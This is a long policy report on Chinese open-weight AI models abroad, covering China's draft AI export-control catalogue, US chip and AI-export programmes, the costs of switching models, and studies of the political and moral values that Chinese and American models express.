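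These two companies have more reason than Alibaba to charge. They have no large cloud business, so when another company hosts a model such as Kimi, its developer loses a sale and gains little besides publicity. MiniMax and Z.ai have also had to satisfy shareholders since listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek may soon face similar pressure, because it reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

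The companies mostly charge for large-scale use, which makes sense if their main worry is other businesses reselling their work. Small models bring in little revenue but attract many developers, so they are probably the last models a Chinese company would stop giving away.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry published the proposal as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) and accepted comments until 15 November. It set no date for the final version, and the details below come from the draft.

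In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added content-recommendation technology to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) traces the new draft to a more recent dispute. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it would remain independent. The draft would give officials a clearer basis for stopping such a transfer.

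A large model's core technology would become restricted, meaning that a company needs a licence to export it, if the model met any one of three conditions that 荣 lists:

- training used at least 10^26 computing operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Engineers estimate the computing used in the main stage of training with a rule of thumb:

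training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Most large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the compute threshold. A model that used 100 billion parameters per token would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. Later stages of training add to the total, but a Chinese company is likely to cross the parameter threshold first.

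Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten, so it would meet the third condition instead. That condition is the hardest to plan for, because a model's rank depends on which leaderboard is used and what competitors release next month.

A model of any size could also fall under the rules because of its training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category for national security, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", the next category down. Separate provisions cover AI agents, chip design and the links between chips in large computing clusters.

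What matters most to foreign users is how they get the model.

| How the user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Outside the rules |
| Downloads weights that the company publishes later | The company gets an automatic licence |
| Uses an API, app, website or online software | Outside the rules |
| Runs a lightweight version on a local device | Outside the rules |
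| Uses a copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may apply |
| Has the company install unpublished weights on the user's servers | Covered, and the company may need an ordinary licence |

The commerce ministry's announcement exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. On the same day, a ministry spokesperson explained how the rules treat APIs and overseas installations. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, confirms that future open releases above 2 trillion parameters would qualify for automatic licences.

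"Automatic" is supposed to mean that a company can export almost as soon as it reports the export, so the draft is fairly generous to open models. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said that officials adjusted some of its AI provisions after hearing companies' concerns, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

Even so, the government would learn of each major release in advance, which would make it easier to stop one. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about a stricter measure, limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

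Part of the draft is aimed at friendly governments. Xinhua quotes the spokesperson as promising easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. Membership might then affect how quickly a country gets Chinese technology that is not already public.

### The registration duty

Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and must continue until the final catalogue takes effect. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and it covers exports already under way. The company has to report the recipient, country, intended use and expected value, but foreign users don't have to file anything.

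Open releases have continued. 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gone ahead with open releases and licensing abroad. The account had an interest in calming foreign customers, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were also public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The new duty evidently didn't stop releases in its first week.

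### What the draft would mean for three users

A start-up in Lagos that uses DeepSeek's API would see no change, because the rules don't cover API access, however powerful the model is. If Beijing later restricted API access too, the start-up could buy access to the same open model from a host in another country. It couldn't do that with a closed model like ERNIE 5.0.

A ministry already running DeepSeek on its own servers is safer still. The draft doesn't cover the model's weights because they are public, so the ministry can keep using and retraining its copy. It would need to be careful only if it hired a Chinese company to install something unpublished, such as a stronger version of the model. The company might then need a licence, and applying for one could delay the project.

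A bank waiting for the next Kimi has more to worry about, because Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold and its successor probably will be too. If Moonshot publishes the new weights, it should get an automatic licence and the bank can download them as before. If Moonshot keeps them closed, the bank could use the API without an export licence, but it would have to send customers' data to someone else's servers, which its regulator might not allow. A private copy on the bank's own machines would probably require an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse.

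The draft therefore gives Moonshot a small extra reason to sell API access, which needs no licence. Automatic licensing should make the difference minor for open releases, but even a minor difference may influence a company that already wants more revenue.

### Washington's chip rule and the delayed models

The more immediate threat to new releases comes from the United States. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies now need licences for such arrangements.

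Earlier controls limited the sale of chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them elsewhere. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The new rule targets deals like that, but it doesn't prevent anyone in Malaysia or Nigeria from using Qwen.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company missed that date, partly because American developers had got better at blocking distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

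Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, so a year's wait for the next Kimi is a bad case rather than a forecast. The accounts of Moonshot and Z.ai come from anonymous sources, and Z.ai didn't immediately comment.

Chinese companies have adapted to chip shortages before, and Z.ai is already trying to do so again. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is roughly true, a chip shortage may lead to smaller models rather than fewer. Smaller models would suit most users in poorer countries better because they are much cheaper to run.

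### Who needs the next release?

Many users could skip several releases without much harm. A model that translates farming advice into Luganda will do it just as well next year, and the service using it can include current prices or a new law with each question.

Staying with an old model does become expensive relative to the alternatives. Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given quality falls about 13-fold a year implies:

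cost of an old model relative to a new one = 13^(months since release ÷ 12)

After six months, the old model costs about 3.6 times as much as a new one of the same quality, and after a year, 13 times as much. These figures overstate the extra cost for someone who self-hosts, because cheaper chips and better software also reduce the cost of running old weights.

For a small service, even a 13-fold price difference may not justify switching models. The farming service with 50,000 users would pay about $360 a month for DeepSeek's cheapest model at off-peak rates. A replacement at a thirteenth of the price would save it $332 a month, which might not cover an engineer's time to test the new model. A company that spends $50,000 a month on AI would have more reason to switch, as would a software firm whose competitors have better coding tools.

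Speakers of less widely used languages have more to gain from new releases than English speakers do. In African languages, Alibaba's free upgrade from Qwen 3 4B to Qwen 3.5 4B delivered about 60% of the gain that Yu and colleagues got by retraining the older model. A team that can't afford to retrain a model would lose a lot if such releases stopped.

### Could other open models replace the Chinese ones?

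Developers who use small and medium-sized Chinese models can already switch to open models from American companies. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. Its sizes range from a model that runs on a phone to one with 31 billion parameters, which does very well in Indian languages. Other recent options include Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b remained popular for months after its release in August 2025. Sunbird's use of both Qwen and Gemma suggests that even a small team can switch.

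A team that plans to retrain a model on African languages might lose some quality by switching from Qwen to Gemma, because Qwen 3 gained more than Gemma 3 from such retraining. Newer versions could easily have changed which model gains more.

Users have much less choice among the largest open models. Mistral Large 3, one of the biggest from outside China, has 675 billion parameters, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion. Size is only a rough guide to quality, but in August 2026 Stanford's AI institute also considered those two the most powerful open models. American companies have generally kept their best models closed because those models bring in most of their AI revenue.

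Nvidia is probably the most dependable Western supplier of open models, since every company that runs one needs chips. Google also has a reason to continue, because small open models can bring developers to its cloud and to Android. OpenAI's commitment looks weaker. Days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, and it released gpt-oss that August. If Chinese competition prompted that change, OpenAI could release fewer open models once Chinese companies do.

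Most developers in Africa, South Asia and Latin America could therefore manage without new Chinese releases, at some cost in quality and effort. The bank that wants to run a model stronger than Kimi K3 on its own servers would probably still need them. If the next Kimi came out late or closed, the bank would have to stay with K3, accept a weaker Western model, or send its data to a closed service.

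## What do China, the United States and Europe offer, and how hard is it to leave?

China and the United States both want foreign governments to adopt more than their models. China combines free model weights with training, cloud services and membership of a new international organisation. The US government promotes complete AI systems from American companies. Europe offers less, mostly infrastructure funding and Mistral. Switching to another supplier's model is fairly cheap, perhaps a few thousand dollars for a small application, but a government that also has to replace its chips could pay several times as much.

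### China's offer

The most visible part of China's offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says its aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Brazil, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Pakistan among the founders. Chatham House adds South Africa and Senegal, and describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, although they include Russia.

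WAICO is a forum for agreeing rules and doesn't supply models. At the conference that launched it, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. If more than 100 countries share them equally, each will get fewer than ten a year. China plans to provide the places through cooperation centres in groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Membership could be more useful to a government that wants Chinese technology subject to export restrictions, because Beijing has promised easier exports for cooperation among members.

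Xi made another proposal in September 2026 at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and South Africa. He suggested an open-source community for cooperation on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South*. Anyone can already download Qwen or DeepSeek, so the community would be useful mainly if it helped people adapt and run them.

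Huawei's training schemes are far larger than the state's. Sharma reports that the company has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, in addition to the 300,000 in Pakistan. The number who complete training may differ from the number pledged, and a short online course may count the same as months of engineering practice. But people who learn on Huawei's systems will find them easier to recommend when they later work for a bank or a ministry.

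Chinese companies also sell the computing that free models need. Huawei has opened a cloud region (a group of data centres that serves nearby customers) in Egypt and launched an Arabic-language AI model alongside it. Alibaba opened its first cloud region in Mexico in February 2025. According to Sharma, Z.ai pitches "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. A customer could use any one of these services without the others.

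### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting the whole American AI stack. William Kimmitt, the official responsible for it, said in a press release from the department's International Trade Administration that the programme would help ensure the next generation of AI infrastructure "is built on American technology, standards, and values".

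Companies apply in groups, or consortia, led by an American firm. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group to cover five layers:

- chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services
- tools for collecting, preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for a field such as health, farming or government

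A package for a health ministry might therefore contain Nvidia servers, software for preparing patient records, Claude, security tools and an assistant for nurses. The ministry could choose to buy only some of these, but the consortium must be able to supply them all.

The rules bar Chinese companies and companies under majority Chinese ownership from being members, subcontractors or local partners, so a Kenyan installer with a Chinese parent could not take part. The department also refuses any consortium that includes a Chinese open-weight model. A consortium can sometimes include Chinese hardware but must disclose it. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value.

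Models from other countries are easier to include if their weights are open, because an American company can satisfy the ownership rule by installing, adapting and supporting them. A consortium could therefore in principle offer Mistral's or Sarvam's weights, but not Qwen's. It is less clear how the department would treat Karnak, an Egyptian model based on Qwen. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" can supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in its own country.

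Consortia had submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program by the close of the first round on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). That was three times what officials had expected. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, adds that officials were worried about having too few staff for their growing workload.

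The department named its first 33 consortia on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of the consortia, which offers the company's cloud, data tools and AI agents. A second phase, which opened to applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for one deal and supply only the layers that deal needs.

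The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* describes the selected packages as a "menu" that American diplomats now present to foreign buyers. Selected companies get introductions to officials, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for government finance, but no guarantee of a licence, loan or customer. Cheap credit would probably matter most to a poor country, and a referral is only a chance to apply for it.

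Five months before the selections, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) made a more basic criticism in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, arguing that the government should use the scheme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce somewhat bears out their point, since its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The better test will be whether American finance enables a project, in Senegal for example, that no company would have built on its own.

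The largest recent deal was with Qatar, a much richer customer. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

Brazil fared worse that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, because American officials see a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the companies meet reporting rules, so Amazon can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can. The rule targets smuggling and Chinese firms, but it also gives Brazilians another reason to rent from an American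 cloud provider.

### American companies' own deals

American cloud companies were spending heavily abroad before the programme selected anyone. In October 2025 Google said it would invest about $15 billion over five years in an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, in southern India. Two months later Microsoft promised India $17.5 billion over four years. Amazon said it would invest $35 billion in India by 2030, though that covers its retail business as well as its cloud.

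Africa gets much less. In March 2025, Microsoft announced a plan worth 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) for South Africa, the African country with the most AI users relative to its population. That is less than a fiftieth of its commitment to India. These companies invest where they expect customers, and most African governments have small technology budgets.

American companies also train people. Microsoft aims to teach AI skills to 20 million Indians by 2030, more than 40 times as many people as Huawei has pledged to train in sub-Saharan Africa and Pakistan combined. If training creates loyalty to a supplier, American companies should benefit at least as much as Chinese ones.

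Nvidia deals directly with local companies and governments. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology group, said in March 2025 that it would install Nvidia's systems in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. In India, Nvidia has worked with Reliance and other large companies on data centres and local-language models. Sharma considers Nvidia the closest thing the United States has to a rival for China's early, generous phase, because it makes money whichever model its customers run. A Cassava customer could run Qwen on American chips inside Africa, but it would come to depend on Nvidia.

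### Europe's smaller offer

In 2021 the European Union launched Global Gateway, its main overseas investment programme, to raise up to €300 billion by 2027, half of it for Africa. The money is for transport, energy, health and education as well as digital projects, so the total does not show how much will go to AI. In June 2025 the EU also announced a "Tech Business Offer", which would combine public and private money for projects in partner countries, such as AI computing, secure networks and digital public services.

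The EU has no close equivalent of Alibaba or Google, which each have leading models of their own and a worldwide cloud. Mistral comes closest on models, but it is much smaller than its American competitors. It raised €1.7 billion in its September 2025 funding round, about a seventh of what Google planned to spend in Visakhapatnam. It also trains its models on American chips.

Mistral's small size may not matter much to a ministry that wants neither an American nor a Chinese model, because a few engineers can support a useful project. It matters more to a government that also wants data centres, loans and training for thousands of officials. That government would have to assemble a European package from several institutions and companies, and would probably still buy from Nvidia.

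### Are free models a repeat of Huawei's networks?

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that China is repeating the strategy that made Huawei the world's largest maker of telecom equipment. Chinese state lenders lent Huawei's customers money to buy networks at prices competitors could not match. Once the equipment was installed, operators kept returning to Huawei for repairs and upgrades. China also gained a leading position in 5G patents and more influence over technical standards.

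Ethiopia's experience shows why such an offer appeals. The country got $1.5 billion in Chinese credit without having to open up its economy, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government awarded very large contracts without competition, faced repayments stretching over a decade, and needed years to recover some bargaining power.

Removing Chinese network equipment can be very expensive. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take it out of rural American networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and Congress had to provide about $3 billion more. After six years, the work is still unfinished. Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of China spying through a backdoor in Huawei's equipment. In her view, Huawei had power because its customers depended on the company.

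In AI, the argument goes, a free model draws customers towards products and services that cost money. A ministry that downloads DeepSeek needs somewhere to run it, and Huawei offers a cloud with DeepSeek already installed and engineers who know how to use it. Over time, the ministry's fine-tuned versions, software and staff become specialised in Chinese products. The ministry also wants the next version of the model, which only DeepSeek can supply.

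Chips could strengthen the connection. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running the day it came out. If Chinese models eventually worked best on Chinese chips, downloading a free model could lead to a large order for Chinese hardware.

### How well does the comparison hold up?

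The comparison with Huawei is weakest for the model itself, as Sharma accepts. A team replacing Qwen can download Gemma the same day and keep using Qwen until the replacement is ready, while a phone company replacing Huawei has to buy new equipment and send workers to thousands of masts.

Developers have also left dominant models before, moving from Mistral's to Meta's and then to Alibaba's Qwen. Teams such as Sunbird and AI Singapore build on both American and Chinese models. Sharma writes that dependence would deepen if this mixing stopped, but there is little sign of it stopping yet. Qwen's large lead in new derivatives is still worth watching, because a model family becomes more convenient to stay with as people make more tools and examples for it.

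Egypt is a useful test of Sharma's theory because it has a Huawei cloud region and a Huawei Arabic model. According to the theory, these should have drawn the government further into Huawei's products. Instead, the communications ministry adapted Alibaba's Qwen for its national model and talked with Microsoft about hosting it. One case can't settle the matter, and the talks may not lead to a deal, but Huawei's presence evidently didn't prevent Egypt from looking elsewhere.

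Sharma also gives no example of AI finance on the scale of Ethiopia's loan. Her Chinese examples are mostly training pledges, a cloud region, sales pitches and Malaysia's retracted plan for Huawei chips. These could grow into something like the telecom programme, but for now they look more like ordinary competition for customers, and Sharma calls the dependence shallow.

She is more convincing about the layers underneath the model, because chips, data centres and cloud contracts are expensive and last for years, much like network equipment. But the same reasoning applies to American suppliers. Sharma observes that African sovereign-AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. A ministry that bought all five layers of an American package could find it just as hard to leave as one that bought everything from Huawei, and if the model were closed, the ministry could not take the weights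 with it.

### What would leaving cost?

A team that switches models must first repeat any fine-tuning on the new one. Engineers must then adapt the software, rewrite the instructions that accompany each question, because models respond differently to the same wording, and check the new model's answers. Staff may also need retraining.

If the farming advice service with 50,000 users moved from DeepSeek's API to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the connection would be easy to change, because many providers, including DeepSeek, accept requests in the same format as OpenAI. Suppose an engineer who costs $150 a day spends five days on software and instructions and ten on tests, and language experts spend ten days checking answers at $50 a day. The service would also pay for both models for a month.

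For a national system, suppose a ministry has adapted a large open model and connected it to 50 government databases. Fine-tuning and testing a replacement might cost $550,000, about the whole budget of Latam-GPT. Each database connection takes 20 engineer-days, and 10,000 officials need a day's training at $30 each. The ministry runs the old and new systems together for six months, at an extra $50,000 a month. The last column also includes 20 new eight-chip servers at $300,000 each.

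| Cost of leaving | Farming service, new API | National system, new model | National system, new model and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and tests | $2,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Software and instructions | $750 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Staff training | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Running both systems | $270 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| New servers | $0 | $0 | $6,000,000 |
| Total | $3,020 | $1,300,000 | $7,300,000 |

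These figures are all illustrative, and different wages or a different number of databases could easily double or halve them. But hardware makes up more than 80% of the final total, so a government that can keep its chips can change its model for much less. Nvidia's chips run nearly all the well-known open models, and Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Moving software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is usually harder, because so many engineers have written for Nvidia's programming tools.

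Whether a change is worth making depends on how much it saves:

months to recover the cost = one-off cost of switching ÷ monthly saving

The farming service would save only $90 a month by moving from DeepSeek to Luna, so it would take nearly three years to recover the $3,020 cost of switching. By then both models would be long out of date. If the service had started with Claude Fable 5.2 at $21,600 a month, moving to DeepSeek would save $21,240 a month and recover the cost within a week. A small switching cost can therefore deter a customer only when competitors charge similar prices.

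Fine-tuning a new model adds little computing cost. If an eight-chip server rents for $20 an hour, repeating Sunbird's eight hours of bulk training would cost $160, and 20 attempts would cost $3,200. People are the larger expense, because speakers of each of 31 Ugandan languages have to judge whether the new model is better.

A ministry that rents cloud computing doesn't have to buy servers. Since 2024 the three largest American cloud companies have offered to waive the fees for transferring data out when a customer leaves completely. The ministry's engineers would still have to rebuild anything that relied on the old provider's own databases, log-in system or security tools, and that work could take longer than switching AI models.

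Delays can matter more than the price. New servers may take months to arrive, and the Brazilian government's supplier would now need an American licence for advanced chips. The government's procurement rules may also require a new tender. A ministry can make a later move easier by keeping its training text and test questions, insisting on the right to export its data, and buying the model separately from the machines.

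### Why buyers mix suppliers

Many adopters deliberately deal with both China and the United States. Brazil helped to found WAICO in 2026 while its government lawyers had a contract for OpenAI's models. South Africa, which has declined to side with either Washington or Beijing on AI, also joined. Sharma describes such countries as shrewd and says they have had reason to doubt both patrons. They can accept Chinese training, American cloud investment and a French research partner without agreeing to any supplier's wider aims.

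These diplomatic offers probably matter much less to people choosing their own chatbots, as Wang and Siler-Evans suggested in their RAND study. WAICO is too new to have changed anyone's habits, and an agreement signed in Shanghai seems unlikely to affect which app a student in São Paulo picks. The offers are more likely to influence which cloud a ministry rents or which engineers it hires.

Mixing models also costs money. If the farming service spent five engineer-days every three months testing a second model, it would pay $3,000 a year for a backup it might never need. Testing would cost far more for a national system, and a small ministry may not have the engineers to do it.

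The suppliers also must not share the risk the buyer is trying to avoid. A ministry that splits its work between Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds can press both for lower prices, but a single order from Washington could cut off its access to both.

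## Do models from different countries express different values?

Chinese and American models differ sharply in what they say about Chinese politics. They are much more alike on everyday moral questions, where both tend to answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Someone in Accra who wants advice about a marriage would probably get similar answers from Qwen and ChatGPT, but might get different ones when asking about China's treatment of the Uyghurs or for help with a petition. Researchers have tested European models too little to say much about them.

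### Where values enter a model

A model's training text is the first influence on how it answers a question such as whether it is wrong to put an elderly parent in a care home. If most of that text comes from English-language websites, more of its writers will probably treat this as a personal choice than as a breach of family duty.

Developers then train the model on feedback. People, or another AI model, compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Written rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's "Model Spec", guide this stage. If the rules stress the user's own wishes, raters will prefer different answers about the care home than if they stress duty to parents.

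The company that runs a chatbot can also give the model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a political topic (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*). Finally, a separate program called a filter can check questions and answers and block some of them.

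| Where values enter | Do they travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|
| Training text | Yes |
| Human or AI feedback | Yes |
| The developer's written rules | Yes, as far as training has taught the model to follow them |
| Hidden instructions in an app | Usually not, because whoever runs the copy writes new ones |
| Filters on a service | No |

DeepSeek restricts R1's answers through both app filters and training. The filters in the official app can interrupt or overwrite an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). A downloaded copy still avoids some subjects because DeepSeek trained the model under Chinese rules. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) examined the internal activity of R1 and Qwen3 and found in each a pattern associated with the Chinese government's positions.

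A downloaded model can be more one-sided than the same company's chatbot. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, compared two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on the same questions. The plain model, running on Hugging Face, followed Beijing's line on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the internet, gave balanced answers to some of the questions and cited Human Rights Watch. It began answering others, then replaced the text with a refusal. A ministry that ran Kimi on its own servers would avoid the website's filter, but it would lose the web search unless it added its own.

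### What governments and companies require

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed this process, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

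The regulator checks that companies comply. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content. Only BaiChuan's change would clearly affect foreigners who download a model, because changing the training data changes the model's weights.

The rules apply to services for the public in China, so they do not bind a Kenyan start-up that runs Qwen on its own server. They still affect the start-up indirectly, because Alibaba has little reason to train a separate model for foreigners.

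The United States has no similar law, and its constitution would make one hard to defend in court. But in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. The government issued guidance that December on how to write this into contracts. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company that trains one model for everyone could pass the order's effects on to users abroad, as Alibaba does with the effects of Chinese law.

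American developers largely make their own rules. In their documents, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for balance on contested political questions, though a few people in California decide what counts as balanced. The EU's AI Act bans some uses and requires documentation, but it doesn't specify what Mistral's models should say about politics.

### Early evidence of a Western outlook

Most early research tested American models and compared their answers with surveys of people. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, later extended the work to GPT-4o. They gave five versions of GPT ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as respect for authority. The answers place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival and security to "self-expression",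 which includes tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The researchers placed each model on the same map and measured how far it was from each country:

distance = √((difference on first axis)² + (difference on second axis)²)

GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20. Ghana (3.95), Libya (4.00) and Jordan (4.10) were among the most distant of the 107 countries and territories. All five GPT versions leaned towards self-expression.

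Telling GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. It worked very well for Jordan, where the distance fell to 0.36. But the distance stayed the same or grew for 29% of countries and territories. Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43, presumably because the model exaggerated what it took to be typically Finnish.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared models from different countries without using questionnaires. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own descriptions and asked how positive the writer seemed about each person.

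Models from Western companies rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favourably. Chinese models rated people known for criticising China especially harshly. The contrast was strongest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

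The few European models did not form a separate bloc. The researchers grouped France's Mistral with the American companies. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was a progressive outlier when it answered in French or Spanish. None of the 19 models came from Africa, South Asia or Latin America, and the study did not test the models in Hindi, Swahili or Portuguese.

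### Do Chinese models give Chinese moral advice?

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Chinese models give answers to moral questions that are closer to those of Chinese people. It gave ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, two surveys that thousands of Chinese and American people had already answered. In one, the models rated 36 statements about values such as care, loyalty and purity. In the other, they rated how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty.

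The researchers ran each survey 20 times per model and averaged the answers. They then adjusted for some respondents' tendency to give higher ratings to everything, and calculated how closely each model's pattern of ratings matched each person's. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and –1 means they are opposite.

On both surveys, all 20 models matched Americans more closely than they matched Chinese people. On the 19 actions, the average match score was about 0.30 higher for Americans. That gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the other survey, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap. Matching the language of the questions to the respondents' nationality, or telling the model that it was Chinese or American, raised the scores by about 0.04 at most.

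An earlier study found American models more individualist and Chinese models more collectivist, but it is much weaker evidence because it compared just two models from each country with 30 Chinese university students. Haslett and colleagues' first survey has a problem too, because the average Chinese answers matched individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese people. The 19 actions separated the two nationalities more clearly.

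The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers train on a lot of English text, much of it American. Some may also have trained on the answers of American models, as American companies allege. Developers could still add strict rules on a few political subjects later, which would produce models that sound American on topics like divorce but give the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

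Neither survey shows how close the models' values are to those of Nigerians or Peruvians. But if Chinese and American models answer alike, a Nigerian who finds ChatGPT's moral advice too American is unlikely to find Qwen's much better.

Political language can also appear in answers about daily life. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, describes a 2025 study that found Communist Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. Someone planning a holiday in Tibet could therefore come across Party slogans without asking about politics.

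### Can researchers survey a language model?

Surveys are cheap and let researchers compare models with real populations. But Buyl and colleagues note that models' answers can change with the exact wording of a question, and that models favour options in certain positions on a multiple-choice list, whereas the order of the options does not usually change whether a person prefers democracy.

Survey answers also differ from the ones chatbots normally give. Haslett and colleagues told the models to reply only with a number, but a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband would normally get several paragraphs and perhaps a question about her safety. Knowing whether the model rates divorce 6 or 8 out of 10 would not help her much in predicting that reply.

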